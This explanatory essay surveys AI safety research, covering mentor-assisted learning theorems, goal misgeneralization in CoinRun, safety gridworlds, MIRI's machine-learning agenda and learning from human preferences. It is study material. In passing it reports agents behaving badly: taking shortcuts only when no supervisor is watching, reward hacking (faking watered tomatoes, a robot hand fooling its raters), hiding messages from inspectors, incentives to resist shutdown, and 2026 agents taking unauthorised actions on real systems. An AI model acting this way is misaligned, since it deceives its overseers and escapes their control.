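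Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor at almost all times. The bound grows with the logarithm of 1/*w*, where *w* is the true environment's starting weight, so it avoids the enormous factors in the 2021 imitation bound. The safety theorem addresses reward maximizers that wait for a simple event that has never happened before. It shows that only a mentor, and not the optimizing part of the agent, can be the first to trigger a sufficiently simple event that a program can recognize. The theorem does not cover events that need a long description, and it does not protect against an event once a mentor has triggered it.

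### How good the mentor has to be

Each of these results replaces some knowledge of the environment with an assumption about the mentor.

| Work | What the mentor has to do | How well the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, both papers | Follow one fixed policy from a class the agent knows | Nearly as well as the mentor |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and take the best action with at least some small probability in every state | Nearly as well as possible |
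| Ebtekar and Cohen | Avoid any event that the agent should avoid | At least about as well as the best mentor |

Kosoy's mentor can perform poorly. If every action is safe and the agent only has to learn which gives the most reward, a mentor who chooses at random is good enough. But the mentor has to be perfectly safe, and must know a safe action even in situations that only the agent would have got into. If the mentor takes a risky action even once and no harm follows, the agent rules out every hypothesis in which a mentor would never take it, and may conclude that the action is safe.

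The theorems of Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make fatal errors, but the guarantee is then less useful. A mentor with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round is almost certain to cause one within a million rounds, and so is an agent that does nearly as well. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists.

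All these mentors also have to respond before the agent acts, which Christiano had assumed to be impossible. A doctor supervising a surgical robot could plausibly take over in time, but someone supervising thousands of fast automated decisions could not. But a mentor needs to know only one safe thing to do now, while Christiano's oracle had to recognize every catastrophic transcript that the search might produce.

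*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut proved that acting only when an input seems familiar enough can give sublinear regret when inputs are i.i.d., although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to begin exploring, so sublinear regret is impossible. An algorithm that acts in the first round whatever the input can have infinite expected regret.

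## Whether the theorems' assumptions hold for trained neural networks

The learners in these theorems keep a list of hypotheses, or at least choose from a known class of policies. Most working systems are neural networks, which engineers train by gradient descent. This procedure adjusts a very large number of settings a little at a time to reduce the error on the training examples. A network keeps no list of hypotheses, so researchers need experiments to find out how much of the theory applies to it.

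Christiano was fairly optimistic that gradient descent achieves an online regret bound in practice, and said in a later online exchange with Yudkowsky that all the evidence so far seemed consistent with this. A network may do badly when the data change, but engineers can keep retraining it on the new data until it stops failing. He thought the harder problem was a small number of disastrous errors. Engineers can't retrain a system if its first error in a new situation is to dismantle the mechanism that was supposed to correct it.

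Yudkowsky expected learned functions to contain odd exceptions, inputs that look typical of the training data but on which the network doesn't do what its designers intended. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misread them, had already exposed such exceptions. Another participant worried about an agent that behaves well while a hidden 1 percent of its computation checks whether it is still being tested.

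Both men could be right, since a regret bound counts errors only after they have happened. A network might correct itself quickly after seeing the relevant examples but give no warning beforehand. The experiments since 2016 suggest that this often happens.

### An agent that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

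This is the same kind of failure as in the tank parable, but this one certainly happened. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes.

A raw score can hide the failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's skill at staying alive could account for the entire 3.63-point difference.

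Langosco and colleagues also checked which wrong rule the agent had learned. They let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these did not discernibly change when a coin was present. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different wrong rules from the same data.

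When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. The same kind of network could therefore learn the correct rule, so realizability was not the assumption that failed. The original levels were consistent with two rules, and the agent learned one of them. The improvement also fits Christiano's view that networks correct themselves when they get the relevant data.

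Nobody has a general rule for how much variety in training is enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese, and varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

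Sometimes the right generalization is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training data did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might have been unsure too.

### Rare exceptions and average reward

A little variety may not be enough, because ordinary training aims at a high average reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that this can fail. They scaled rewards so that the reward for a level is between 0 and 1, and assumed that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible.

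Suppose the two goals lead to different behavior in a share α of the training levels, and a policy pursues the wrong goal in every level. It loses at most 1 in each level where the goals differ and nothing in the others, so its average is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. With ε = 0.01, for example, this can happen even if the goals differ in one level in 100.

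The loss becomes visible when the mix of levels changes. Suppose the two goals require different behavior in a share β of the levels in use, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than *C* in each of them. Then, by the theorem, some policy that is acceptable in training falls short by more than β*C*. For β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.8, that is more than 0.72 out of 1. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which of the acceptable policies a network tends to learn. In CoinRun, training with just 2 percent random levels already helped a great deal.

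The paper's remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary searches for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for the level. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep placing it away from the end of the level until the agent learns to seek it.

The guarantee has a short proof. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of levels it might meet later. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound gets worse in proportion.

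This resembles Christiano's search for catastrophic transcripts and has similar drawbacks. It assumes realizability, since the proof uses a policy that is optimal everywhere. The developers must also be able to run the agent in the revealing levels and reward it correctly there, which is difficult if nobody has thought about what should happen in such unusual cases. A regret of 0.01 can still mean one fatal failure in every 100 attempts at a level.

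In grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralization, while existing regret-based methods were more robust. These methods did not always find the policy the theorem describes and sometimes misgeneralized too, though the more advanced ones misgeneralized less.

### Networks that learn to disagree

A Bayesian mixture would have kept both "get the coin" and "go to the right" as hypotheses. With neural networks, engineers often train several networks separately instead (an ensemble) and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This can work only if at least one network has learned the right rule, which is a practical version of the grain-of-truth assumption.

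In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) argue that ordinary ensembles often fail this condition because every member tends to learn the same simple rule. In their medical example, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain, and will then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

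Their method, DivDis, makes a network look for the alternatives:

1. The network has a shared body and two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Every head learns to fit the labelled training data.
2. The heads also give answers for unlabelled examples from the new setting. Training pushes these answers towards statistical independence.
3. A person labels a few of the new examples on which the heads disagree most, and the engineers keep the head that does best on them.

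If the heads' outputs are independent, two heads that each output "yes" for half the pictures will agree on about half of them. This makes it more likely that one head is using the animal and the other the background. Rewarding the heads for giving different outputs would not be enough, because one head could reverse every output of another and still depend on the same feature.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In training, every water bird appeared against water and every land bird against land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

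| Method, with two heads or networks | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 percent |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better network after a few labels | 36.0 percent |
| DivDis | 82.4 percent |

The middle row is the most informative for the theory. Choosing between the two ordinary networks hardly helped, which suggests that neither had learned to base its answers on the bird. The grain of truth was missing, although a network could evidently learn the right rule from the same data when pushed to look for it. With only four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two other methods did with 128.

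When only two hypotheses remain, the KWIK bound allows only one question. Lee and colleagues likewise found, in an experiment with pairs of images, that one well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head. So the strict method can work with neural networks if another procedure first reduces their many possible rules to a short list that includes the right one.

DivDis's results were less impressive on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, where its accuracy on the worst group was only 55.0 percent. A rival method reached 81.1 percent when its designers could use group labels to tune it, and 40.6 percent when they could not. DivDis also needs unlabelled examples from the new setting in advance, so it would have helped with the Army's tanks only if someone already had photographs of American tanks on sunny days.

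Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. It could then show a person one picture for each guess and ask which was right. After this answer and further training on levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of the test levels. Without the answer, an agent that pursued both guesses at once got it in 65.42 percent.

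The result shows that one question can identify the right goal in a game with two obvious candidates. According to the paper, this shows that the problem is solvable. But the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the result is difficult to check because the company's algorithm is proprietary.

### Asking for help too late

A mentor helps only if the agent asks before making a mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The researchers took an agent that had trained only on levels with the coin at the end, put it in levels where the coin had been moved, and let it ask for help from a second agent that had trained on such levels. The group included Plaut, who was also first author of the work that proved the theorems about asking for help.

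They first tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action. The agent asked for help whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold based on what was normal in training. This always gave better results than no help. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the wall at the far right and found no coin. It rarely asked when it found the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

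The researchers then used a separate program to detect unusual situations, working from either the raw picture or the agent's internal representation of it. The detector did somewhat better, but asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five measures of uncertainty. Questions asked at random moments at least came early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin.

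To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies directly on the test levels, which is not realistic for most applications. Both did far better than every other method:

- The policy that saw the raw picture asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present, and never when it was absent.
- The policy that saw only the first agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

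Trinh and colleagues concluded that the first agent's representation probably did not include the coin. During training, the coin had given the agent no information beyond what it could get from the end of the level.

CoinRun is a problem for the assumption that advice carries over between similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume only that the agent's situation can be described in some way that makes small distances mean small differences in risk, and such a description may well exist for CoinRun. But the agent also has to measure those distances. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels of the image and may not change the agent's own representation at all, so a level in which the right action has changed looks familiar by either measure.

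The results are more encouraging about how much help a policy needs from its mentor. The policy that saw the raw image got excellent results while asking for help in only a small share of the steps. However, the experiment did not account for the value of the mentor's time, which Trinh and colleagues left out because it varies so much between applications. The mentor was also a program that could answer at any moment.

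### Predicting errors on new data

The CoinRun levels were artificial. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of shifts that arise in real applications. One of its data sets, Camelyon17, contains images of tissue that may include a tumour. The classifier trains on images from some hospitals and is tested on images from another, which look different. An ordinary network classified about 93 percent of images correctly at the hospitals it had trained on and about 70 percent at the new one.

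Unlabelled images from elsewhere can help. Lee and colleagues compared six methods that used them, on a data set with 455,954 labelled and 600,030 unlabelled images. Accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 67.7 percent for the weakest method to 90.4 percent for DivDis. So the network could learn a rule that worked at both kinds of hospital, which supports realizability in this case. But an engineer without labels from the new hospital would not know how accurate their chosen method was there.

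Unsupervised risk estimation aims to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels, which Steinhardt and Liang could do if the input had three independent parts. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a much simpler method. Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of labelled test examples. Engineers find the confidence level that 90 percent of those examples exceed. If only 75 percent of the new examples exceed it, they estimate that the network's accuracy on the new data is 75 percent. In experiments that included WILDS data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

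The same paper proved that no such method can work without some assumption about how the data have changed, because unlabelled examples look the same whichever labels are correct. For example, if birds and backgrounds are evenly mixed, a network that classifies pictures by background is wrong about half the time when the labels describe the bird, but never wrong when they describe the background.

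Garg and colleagues' method assumes that the network becomes less confident as it makes more errors. This was true often enough to give good estimates in their tests, but the CoinRun agent showed little uncertainty as it went past the coin, which is a reason not to rely on the assumption.

### Language models that guess

Language models could in principle follow the KWIK rule directly, since they can write "I don't know", but they often invent an answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this to the statistics of the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. It proves that, apart from some correction terms, a model trained this way produces false statements at least twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid.

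The assumption about similar inputs fails completely for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, however similar the two people are. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A guess that is right with probability *p* then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater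 than *t*.

The penalty for an error is 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 99 points at *t* = 0.99. As *t* approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit and the test becomes the KWIK game.

OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models of that time on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 percent | 24 percent | 75 percent |
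| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52 percent | 22 percent | 26 percent |

The newer model abstained far more often and made about a third as many errors, while its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower. The usual scoring method still ranked it below the older model. It was also far from a KWIK learner, because it answered only 48 percent of the questions and more than half of those answers were wrong. The figures show that models can learn to abstain in roughly the right places, but not that they can reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

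### Learning without accidents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments much like those "Concrete Problems" had proposed. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In most, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. Leike and colleagues trained two leading reinforcement learning agents of the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each environment.

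In the test of distributional shift, the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge. After training the agent, the researchers moved the bridge by one cell. Rainbow then scored −72.5 on average and A2C −78.5. In some runs the agent went straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

The agents had trained on only one layout, so the result is little evidence of what more varied training could achieve. But it does show that the assumption about similar inputs is a strong one. A one-cell change is about the smallest possible in such a world, yet it can make the old route fatal. In that case, Plaut and colleagues' condition can hold only if its constant *L* is at least 1/*d*, where *d* is the distance between the two layouts. The bound on the added risk grows with *L*.

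The safe exploration test takes place on an island, where an agent breaks if it enters the water. At every step, both agents tested received their distance to the nearest water. Each learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. The distance reading made no difference because neither algorithm had any way to use it. Supplying outside information about danger is therefore not enough, since an ordinary learning algorithm may not take it into account.

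A third environment is relevant to mentors who check only some of an agent's work. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points if it takes a shortcut while the supervisor is present. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Random checks, like those in Christiano's imitation scheme, therefore depend on the system being unable to tell when a check is coming.

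Leike and colleagues pointed out that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none. They also noted that their test worlds leave out every difficulty that comes from complexity.

Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), was more realistic. Simulated robots have to reach places, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. They receive a reward for the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, and the aim is to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

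Agents that learned only from the reward did the tasks well but often behaved unsafely. A simple method that raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour until such behaviour falls to the set limit worked fairly well. Constrained policy optimization did worse at keeping to the limit, despite theoretical bounds on how far it could exceed it. Its theory relies on approximations that are less accurate for large neural networks in complicated tasks. Even a method that meets the limit controls only the average amount of unsafe behaviour, and it learns to do so by having accidents.

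Those accidents cause no real damage in a simulator. But in 2026, agents in training and evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on real systems, and both companies paused some of their training.

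## Which problems were stated as theorems or as experiments, and what followed

Only some of MIRI's topics came with theorems, and only some in "Concrete Problems" with experiments, although the claims each group wanted to make suggest that all of them should have. Several MIRI topics had no theorem to aim for, and "Concrete Problems" drew on work in statistics and control theory that had proofs.

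Even MIRI did not expect to prove that a whole system was safe. In a public question session, its researchers said they didn't generally think in terms of "proving the friendliness" of an AI (MIRI, 2016). They thought one could probably prove statistical facts about a component, such as that its error rate vanishes under certain assumptions, but they weren't sure how useful such proofs would be. They thought the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have.

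### Goals that sensors cannot capture

Reward hacking, from "Concrete Problems", and environmental goals, from MIRI's list, both arise because a designer wants something to be true in the world but can only reward the system for what its sensors report. If the cleaning robot's designers notice that clean offices go with heavy use of bleach, and reward the robot for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible defences, from capping the reward to planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires, but gave no bound for any of them. Earlier work on the problem had been mostly theoretical, so they proposed experiments in simulated worlds where an agent can distort its own perception, for example by changing the light around it.

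Leike and colleagues later built something similar into their grid worlds. An agent waters tomatoes and earns a reward for each one that looks watered, but it can step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. Both agents they tested learned to step on that square.

Taylor and colleagues had the beginnings of a formal model, which they illustrated with a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. The designers identify one state of the world, *G*, that certainly contains a sandwich. A function φ reduces each state to a few numbers, and the system scores a state by how close its numbers are to those of *G*. A printed picture of a sandwich, with a rock on the scale to match the weight, would produce the same sensor readings as a real sandwich for now, but not if the camera moved. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it should therefore give the picture and the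 sandwich different numbers.

It would not catch a system that plugs its sensors into a virtual world where there is always a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggested requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it could still see an empty table, so that state should be far from *G*. If the distance is 10, and one step can change φ by at most 1, the first state in the virtual world is at least 9 away from *G*. A system that entered in many small steps might still reach *G*. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the idea needed more formal and experimental work.

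### Definitions of impact

Side effects are another problem that both groups studied. MIRI approached them through impact measures, which score how much a system changes the world. Both groups considered comparing the results of a robot's plan with what would happen if it did nothing, because a robot that simply minimized the distance between the present state and the initial one would also undo changes made by other people.

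Amodei and colleagues pointed out that doing nothing can cause harm, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Taylor and colleagues described a system that builds a house and is penalized for its impact. The owner's life in the house would affect the local economy and the owner's career, and these effects would count as impact, so the system could improve its score by finishing the house and keeping the owner out.

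In information theory, an agent's influence can be defined exactly as its empowerment, the most information that its possible actions can carry about its future state. Penalizing empowerment might keep a robot out of powerful positions. But if an agent's only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million houses, its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

All these measures are precise, but nobody could show that a low score meant little harm. Amodei and colleagues hoped eventually to prevent or at least bound the harm from side effects. As a first test, they proposed having an agent move a block past vases it had not been told to avoid, with a new layout in every episode. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, later penalized agents for changing their ability to achieve other goals. The penalty reduced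 side effects in small grid worlds even when they chose the other goals at random.

### Limits on what a system pursues

Conservative concepts are classifications that exclude strange borderline cases. In MIRI's example, a system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. It might make a tiny one, because that is cheap to make and the simplest rule still accepts it. A rule that accepts only the original 10,000 screwdrivers wouldn't work either, since the system can't copy any of them exactly. Taylor and colleagues wanted a concept between these two, but they did not know whether it could be defined precisely. Among other things, they suggested accepting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. For a KWIK learner, that would mean objects that every remaining hypothesis accepts.

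Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without trying too hard. Telling a system to stop at a good enough plan does not guarantee this. If the system must be 99.9 percent confident of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

This topic did have a theorem, about the "quantilizer" that Taylor had proposed. Its designers choose a base distribution over actions, such as the plans a person might come up with. The quantilizer ranks these actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of the distribution's probability. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as great. If a random plan has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance is at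 most one in 10,000. A system that always took the top-ranked plan would have no such limit, because that plan might be the disastrous one.

The designers still need a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 percent usually solves the task. MIRI also proposed an experiment on this topic, using a series of games with glitches that a clever player could exploit. The aim would be to find methods that get a high score without using the glitches.

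The last topic on MIRI's list is averting instrumental incentives. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Rewarding the system for shutting down on request doesn't solve this, because the system then has a reason to make people want to shut it down. Some formal designs gave a system no reason to press or block its own off switch, but Taylor and colleagues thought they needed much improvement. A system that is unsure of its goal may be careful with the people who know what that goal is, but the usual incentives return if it becomes confident of the wrong goal.

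### Judging work that is hard to judge

MIRI's informed oversight problem and the scalable oversight problem in "Concrete Problems" concern different difficulties for the supervisor. In informed oversight, the supervisor may have time to look and still not see what is wrong. For example, a program may plagiarize a novel, which is easier to do than to detect.

Taylor and colleagues gave an example from cryptography, in which a program that draws cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant bits of its pictures. Without the recipient's private key, an inspector has no effective way to tell the messages from random noise, even if the inspector is more intelligent than the program. They considered Christiano's idea that the system should produce a report along with each action, but didn't know what form such reports should take. They wrote that a lot of work remained before anyone would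 know what sort of guarantee to want.

In scalable oversight, the supervisor can judge the agent's work but has time to check only a little of it. Amodei and colleagues modelled this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but its performance in all of them counts. The agent can do well by learning easily observed signs of the true reward. For example, the cleaning robot might learn that visible dirt usually predicts a bad verdict from a thorough inspection. Hiding dirt under a rug would break that link, so a robot that needs reliable feedback has a reason not to do it. They gave no bound for this model. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, showing the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes, and checking whether the agent learned nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. The next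 tests would use Atari games.

### The problems compared

| Problem | Agenda | Formal model | Bound | Test proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity | MIRI | Yes | Proved for simple classes, wanted for richer ones | None | Theorems about asking a mentor |
| Human imitation | MIRI | Yes | Wanted | None | 2021 theorem for visible hypotheses |
| Informed oversight | MIRI | Outline | Unclear what to ask for | None | Research on debate |
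| Environmental goals | MIRI | Partial | None | None in detail | Little direct work |
| Conservative concepts | MIRI | No | None | Probing the limits of anomaly detection | Little direct work |
| Impact measures | MIRI | Yes, with known flaws | None | None | Same work as for side effects |
| Mild optimization | MIRI | Yes, for quantilizers | Proved, given a safe base distribution | Games with glitches | Little testing at scale |
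| Instrumental incentives | MIRI | Yes, with known flaws | Only for special cases | None | No general solution |
| Side effects | Concrete Problems | Yes, with known flaws | Hoped for | Moving a block among vases | Penalties tested in grid worlds |
| Reward hacking | Concrete Problems | Partial | None | Worlds where agents can fool their own senses | Grid-world tests |
| Scalable oversight | Concrete Problems | Yes | None | Rewards shown in 10 percent of episodes | Learning from human preferences |
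| Safe exploration | Concrete Problems | Yes | Proved in restricted settings | Environments with hidden dangers | Benchmarks and further theorems |
| Distributional shift | Concrete Problems | Yes | Proved under strong assumptions | Speech recognizer that knows when it is unsure | Benchmarks and error estimates |
| Which answers to check | Christiano | Yes | Wanted | None | Still open for opaque predictors |
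| Learning with catastrophes | Christiano | Yes | Argued, given an unlimited search | None | Adversarial training, tail-risk estimation |
| Meeting halfway | Christiano | Yes, as a game | Argued informally | None | Little direct work |
| Delegating to copies | Christiano | Outline | None | None | Amplification and debate |

Whether a problem had a bound depended more on how long researchers had been studying it than on who posed it. Amodei and colleagues reviewed a sizable literature on distributional shift and safe exploration, but called their ideas on reward hacking and side effects preliminary. MIRI took its bounds for ambiguity identification from existing work on KWIK learning. Where there was no such literature, as with conservative concepts, MIRI had neither a bound nor an agreed definition.

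### Why MIRI's machine-learning work stopped

In its August 2016 strategy update, MIRI made the new topics a much higher priority. MIRI (2016) expected modest progress from Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey, and said big breakthroughs were hard to predict because the programme was so new.

The next update, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), compared such forecasts with results on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"). MIRI counted most of the machine-learning agenda under two headings, error tolerance (keeping a system safe even if its goal is slightly wrong) and value specification (getting the goal right).

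| Area | Forecast for 2016 | Result for 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The last row covers MIRI's older programme, including its work on reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. That work had met its forecast, while the machine-learning topics had fallen short. The scores cover whole areas and measure only the largest result in each, so they can't show how any of the eight topics fared.

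Taylor had already moved on from the machine-learning agenda, although the update did not announce its end. She and two colleagues were studying how a procedure like Solomonoff induction might produce "misaligned subagents", a problem close to Christiano's worry about hostile hypotheses in a predictor. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that four full-time researchers had joined, and that the organization's priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result. The concentrated effort had therefore ended within about a year of the report's publication. MIRI's researchers still returned to the problems occasionally, but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

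MIRI gave the change in staff as the reason at the time, which fits how the programme began. In the 2016 question session, Nate Soares, who led MIRI, had said the agenda was a natural consequence of hiring researchers with their own views, not a change of strategy. The staffing explanation is harder to reconcile with MIRI's forecasts about AI. MIRI had described the agenda as preparation for a pessimistic scenario in which advanced AI arrives soon and works on much the same principles as existing deep learning. By 2017, its senior staff thought that scenario more likely than before, which by itself was a reason to do more of this work.

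MIRI's later account of its views partly explains this. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was aiming for "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. It was not trying to make current systems more robust. MIRI believed that even great progress on robustness would leave an advanced system built on similar principles too opaque to align in practice. One of its new directions was to look for an alternative to gradient descent that was designed from the start to be transparent, whereas the machine-learning agenda had asked how to make systems like the existing ones safe.

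MIRI remained interested in experiments and, in late 2017, was looking for software engineers, particularly ones with machine-learning experience, to test ideas in code (MIRI 2017). It kept the technical details of that work private, so outsiders could not judge the results. Its public research was closer to the older programme. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) sorted this research into five categories, including modelling an environment that has no sharp boundary with the agent.

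An outside assessment, *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* (2018), found that MIRI had changed direction less than its 2016 announcement suggested, because most of its published work was still on agent foundations. MIRI's own 2024 account of its history supports this, since it does not include the machine-learning agenda as a separate phase. MIRI said it focused on agent foundations from 2013 and mainly on a set of engineering-heavy projects in 2017–2020, and then made policy and communications its top priority.

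"Concrete Problems" led MIRI to spend less time on general outreach to AI researchers and more on working with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

### Learning from human preferences

Scalable oversight had the largest practical consequences of all these problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the true reward. Two of the paper's authors, Christiano and Amodei, had also written "Concrete Problems", which had proposed training a model to predict rewards that the agent can't see. The method repeats four steps:

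1. The agent acts, and a program cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better.
3. A neural network learns to assign rewards that account for the person's choices.
4. The agent trains on these predicted rewards.

The network turns the difference between two clips' total rewards into a predicted probability that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip. If one clip scores 2 points more, that probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent, before adjusting for careless answers.

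A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. On standard tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did, below the 10 percent that Amodei and colleagues had suggested as a first test.

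The researchers trained several reward networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. This approximate form of active learning worked worse on some tasks than choosing clips at random. Feedback also had to continue during training. When people gave all their feedback at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. The agent met different situations as it learned, and Christiano had preferred online guarantees to batch ones because of this kind of change.

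The method did not solve informed oversight. In a demonstration that OpenAI published with the paper, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The person judging the clip had enough time but could not see whether the hand had grasped the object. MIRI had illustrated the same failure with a hypothetical example of a fake sandwich.

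Researchers later applied the method to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result was experimental, and there is no proven bound on how often such a model will do something its raters would have rejected.

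*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) based a research agenda on learned rewards, and it is the clearest record of how the agendas of 2016 influenced later work. It splits the task of making an agent do what its user intends into two parts, learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training the agent to maximize that reward. It cites Amodei and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Christiano among the sources of the problem definitions it builds on. The citation of Taylor and colleagues shows that their MIRI report helped define the problem, but not that any of the report's proposed methods survived.

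### Amplification and debate

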